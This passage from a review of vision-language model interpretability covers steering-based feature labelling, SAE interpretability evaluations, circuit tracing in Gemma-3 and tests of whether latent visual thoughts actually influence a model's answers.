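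The opposite approach is to activate a feature and see what the model describes. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a plain white image, added one feature's direction at every patch, and asked the model what it saw, using the answer as the feature's label. To score the labels, they generated pictures from each one and calculated how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, labels from steering alone scored 67.5%. Labels based on the five images that most activated the feature, with the active regions highlighted, scored 79.1%, and combining the two methods scored 83.8%.

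Steering is therefore the weaker method by itself, but it avoids one common error. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active regions. For 125 of these features, the label from highlighted images named an animal when the feature concerned the background, such as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" for a feature about branches. Steering never made this mistake, but the combined method still made it 116 times despite its higher score.

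Both methods are causal, but Han and colleagues look for what activates a feature, while Ferrando and colleagues look for what the feature affects. A chain requires both, and neither study connects one feature to another.

### How interpretable the features are

Two 2026 evaluations suggest that SAEs for vision models are less interpretable than their reconstruction scores imply. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the labelling test that Cunningham and colleagues used for text. They cut each image into 16 squares and had a model caption each square, so that a language model could label features and predict their activity from the captions.

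They tried three kinds of SAE on three vision models and three sets of images. The SAEs explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations, but the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was only 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability didn't correlate with this score, and they mostly didn't correlate with one another in the expected way.

These low scores are only partly due to the features. Captions lose visual detail, and a square can cut an object in half. Two of the three kinds of SAE were also barely sparse, with about half of their features active at once in one and a fifth in the other. In the third, under 1% were active, and the scores were between 0.28 and 0.43. A user study gives the test some support, since the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62. But that figure comes from 14 images and two features, and its 95% confidence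 interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid captions by comparing features with human annotations of bird photographs and everyday scenes. They match each annotated attribute to a small group of up to three features, then edit a photograph to change only that attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. Their score is

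(average change in features for the added attribute) − (average change in features for the removed attribute)

where a group counts as 1 if any of its features is active and 0 otherwise. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of the edited pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 40%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1. The maximum is 2.

Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits. In one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature can evidently predict an attribute by tracking something that usually appears with it. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, although the largest they tested had only 4,096 features.

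Their score also passed a basic check, falling to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. A popular monosemanticity score, which measures how consistently a feature responds to similar images, changed little in either case. Studies that rely on the monosemanticity score therefore need other evidence.

### Reading images with a language model's features

In many vision-language models, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into image tokens, which the language model processes along with the words. If the language model has an SAE with labelled features, researchers could use it to interpret the image tokens too.

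Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a projector for this purpose and left the vision encoder and language model unchanged. The loss is

L = L(text) + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

The first term is the usual loss on captions and answers. In the second, *e* is an image token's activation at one of several layers, and SAE(e) is its reconstruction from text features. This term pushes the projector to produce image tokens that the text features can describe. On average, this more than tripled the rate at which the most active features matched something in the picture.

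Kravets and colleagues tested whether the features have an effect by changing them only at the patches that show a particular object. In one example, replacing "dog" with "cat" at those patches changed the caption from "A running dog" to "A running cat". Their method did 35% better at removing objects and 47% better at replacing them than the best methods that steer the vision encoder instead.

Whether a feature is most active on the right object depends heavily on the vision encoder. With a small Gemma model, the most active patch lay within the right object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP. Han and colleagues also found the misplaced "Despair" feature in CLIP, so researchers should be especially careful about inferring locations from its features.

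The dog-to-cat edit is good causal evidence about single features, but it doesn't trace how the "dog" feature leads to a word in the caption. It also doesn't show that ordinary vision-language models represent images with text features, because Kravets and colleagues used an extra loss to train the alignment into the model. Without that loss, image tokens came to resemble text in the later layers of Gemma but never did in Llama-3.1-8B.

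In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) instead trained new SAEs on image patches and words together, using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Features in an ordinary SAE often covered fragments of unrelated things, such as a park bench and some of the grass. At layer 15, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Klotz and colleagues' check is a reason not to put much weight on the exact gap.

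To make visual features more coherent, Liao and colleagues grouped neighbouring patches that attend to one another. They added penalties that encourage a feature to cover a whole group and different groups to use different features. The average overlap between features and meaningful image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15. Some of this gain is expected, because the training directly rewards features for covering whole regions. The share of features with consistent meanings in images and text also rose by 4.3% at layer 5, even though the penalties applied only to images. Even so, a feature that is active on both a picture of a dog and the word "dog" may lead to different later features in the two cases.

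### Circuit tracing in a vision-language model

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trace these links in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. They trained an ordinary transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B's language model and built attribution graphs whose inputs are the 256 image tokens and the words. The graphs start after the vision encoder, so they don't show how the encoder turned pixels into those tokens.

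Given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", the model answers "Mars". In the graph, a general visual feature for planets leads to more specific ones, and then to a feature that responds to both the planet's appearance and its name. Features that combine the two appeared only from around layer 20. Planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture contained neither.

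Yang and colleagues then suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found for Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. Like swapping Texas for California, this tests a chain by changing an early step and checking whether the later ones change. However, Yang and colleagues ran the experiment in the replacement model, whereas Lindsey and colleagues ran theirs in the original. The result shows how the replacement model gets from a picture of a planet to its name, but Gemma itself may not work the same way, so Yang and colleagues' claim to have proved the circuits causal is too strong for Gemma.

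Another graph may explain a common error, in which Gemma says that a hand with six fingers has five. The graph has a direct route from the image to the answer through features for a hand and the number 5, but no feature for six. Gemma gave "6" no higher probability than unrelated digits such as 7. Yang and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder doesn't pass on information about the extra finger, but they can't rule out that the language model ignores it. Training a simple classifier to count fingers from the image tokens would be a good first test. If it worked on new images, the information must reach the language model.

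The arithmetic example is less clear. For a picture of a sum such as 1 + 2, the graph contained visual features for the numeral 3, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the calculation is partly visual. But they also found features for mathematical operations and suggest that these do the adding. They acknowledge that they can't easily distinguish features that perform a calculation from features that represent its result.

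The labels also call for caution. To interpret a graph, Yang and colleagues often added 20 to 100 images related to the one they were tracing, such as 30 pictures of sea otters. The extra images made the features easier to interpret, but they could also make a feature for wet fur look like one for sea otters. Yang and colleagues grouped the features by hand, studied one model and judged the interventions by inspection, so the examples are best treated as promising cases.

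*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to paths from parts of an image to words in its caption, and finds that nouns and adjectives depend on a few small regions. *DifFRACT* applies the method to an image generator that turns noise into a picture over several steps, so its transcoders also take the current step into account.

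### Reasoning through visual latent thoughts

Some vision-language models produce a short series of latent thoughts between stretches of text, and these are meant to work like mental images. Developers train them to resemble the encoding of a helpful picture, such as a close-up of the relevant part of the image:

L = L(text) + γ × (distance between the latent thoughts and the encoded picture)

Later in training, they usually drop the second term and reward only the text or the answer.

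*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models by replacing their latent thoughts. The table gives accuracy in percent on VisCoT, a set of questions about details in images. These versions of LanteRn and Monet had also gone through reinforcement learning.

| Latent thoughts | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
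| From part of an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| All zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |
| From the correct close-up | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Neither removing the thoughts nor supplying the correct ones made much difference. Before reinforcement learning, Monet fell from 76% to 41% when zeros replaced its thoughts but scored 78% with no thoughts, so the zeros must have disrupted it in some way other than by removing useful content. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) likewise reports that large changes to the latent thoughts barely affected the answers of Monet or another model, Mirage, even when random noise replaced Mirage's thoughts. The stable accuracy shows that these models don't need the thoughts, though the thoughts could still have some influence, since changing them could make some answers right and others wrong.

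Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data, in which a close-up adds little that the model can't already see in the full image. When they retrained LanteRn with meaningless pause tokens in place of the thoughts, it scored 79%, the same as with correct thoughts. The matched controls for Coconut gave a similar result. When they hid the relevant part of the image during training, so that only the thoughts contained it, the model scored 75% with correct thoughts and about 60% with uninformative ones.

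They also created puzzles in which the model sees a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and has to choose the picture that shows another shape rotated the same way. The model scored 86% with latent thoughts made from a picture of the rotation, but only 30% with thoughts from a random puzzle, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With its own thoughts, which were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next (average cosine similarity 0.98), it scored 33%. The model had therefore learned to use the content of the thoughts but not to produce it.

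In *Mental Imagery That Matters*, Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) compared how much latent thoughts and the written reasoning around them affect a model's answer. In four models, they removed each kind of step, replaced it with one from another problem, or shuffled the order, and measured the probability of the model's original answer. Changing the text usually lowered this probability more than changing the latent thoughts. For Mirage, though, replacing text and replacing latent thoughts gave nearly the same trend lines across examples, so the difference is clearer for removal and shuffling than for replacement.

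To make the latent thoughts matter, Luo and colleagues developed a training method called AnchorSim. Its loss is

L = L(teacher) − λ × (difference between predictions with and without the latent thoughts)

The first term trains the model to match a slowly updated copy of itself that is given the correct answer. The second rewards the model for making different predictions when it can attend to its latent thoughts than when it cannot. Disturbing the latent thoughts changed 15–17% of the model's answers before this training and 29–37% after it. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 59.7% to 62.4%.

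AnchorSim rewards any influence the latent thoughts have, so greater influence alone doesn't show that they contain visual reasoning. Disturbing the thoughts lowered accuracy by up to nine points with AnchorSim but didn't lower it before, which is more encouraging. *CALR* sets out two requirements: the answer must rely on the latent thoughts, and the thoughts must carry the reasoning that leads to it. AnchorSim makes progress on the first. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) enforces it by designing the model so that information from the image can reach the answer only through the thoughts. Even then, the thoughts could pass on a copy of the image, with all the reasoning happening afterwards.

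Testing for a chain requires changing one latent thought at a time. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) replaces a single thought, holds the others fixed and measures the change in the answer's probability. This isolates the thought's direct effect on the answer, but it can't measure any effect the thought has by changing the others.

The rotation puzzles would allow a fuller test, because their wrong options include other plausible rotations. A researcher could insert thoughts for a quarter turn into a puzzle that requires a half turn and see whether the model picks the shape rotated by a quarter turn. A test for a chain would use puzzles with two successive rotations, changing only the thoughts for the first and letting the model produce the rest. If the thoughts form a chain, the later ones should show the shape after the new first turn and the original second turn, and restoring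 the original later thoughts should bring back the original answer.
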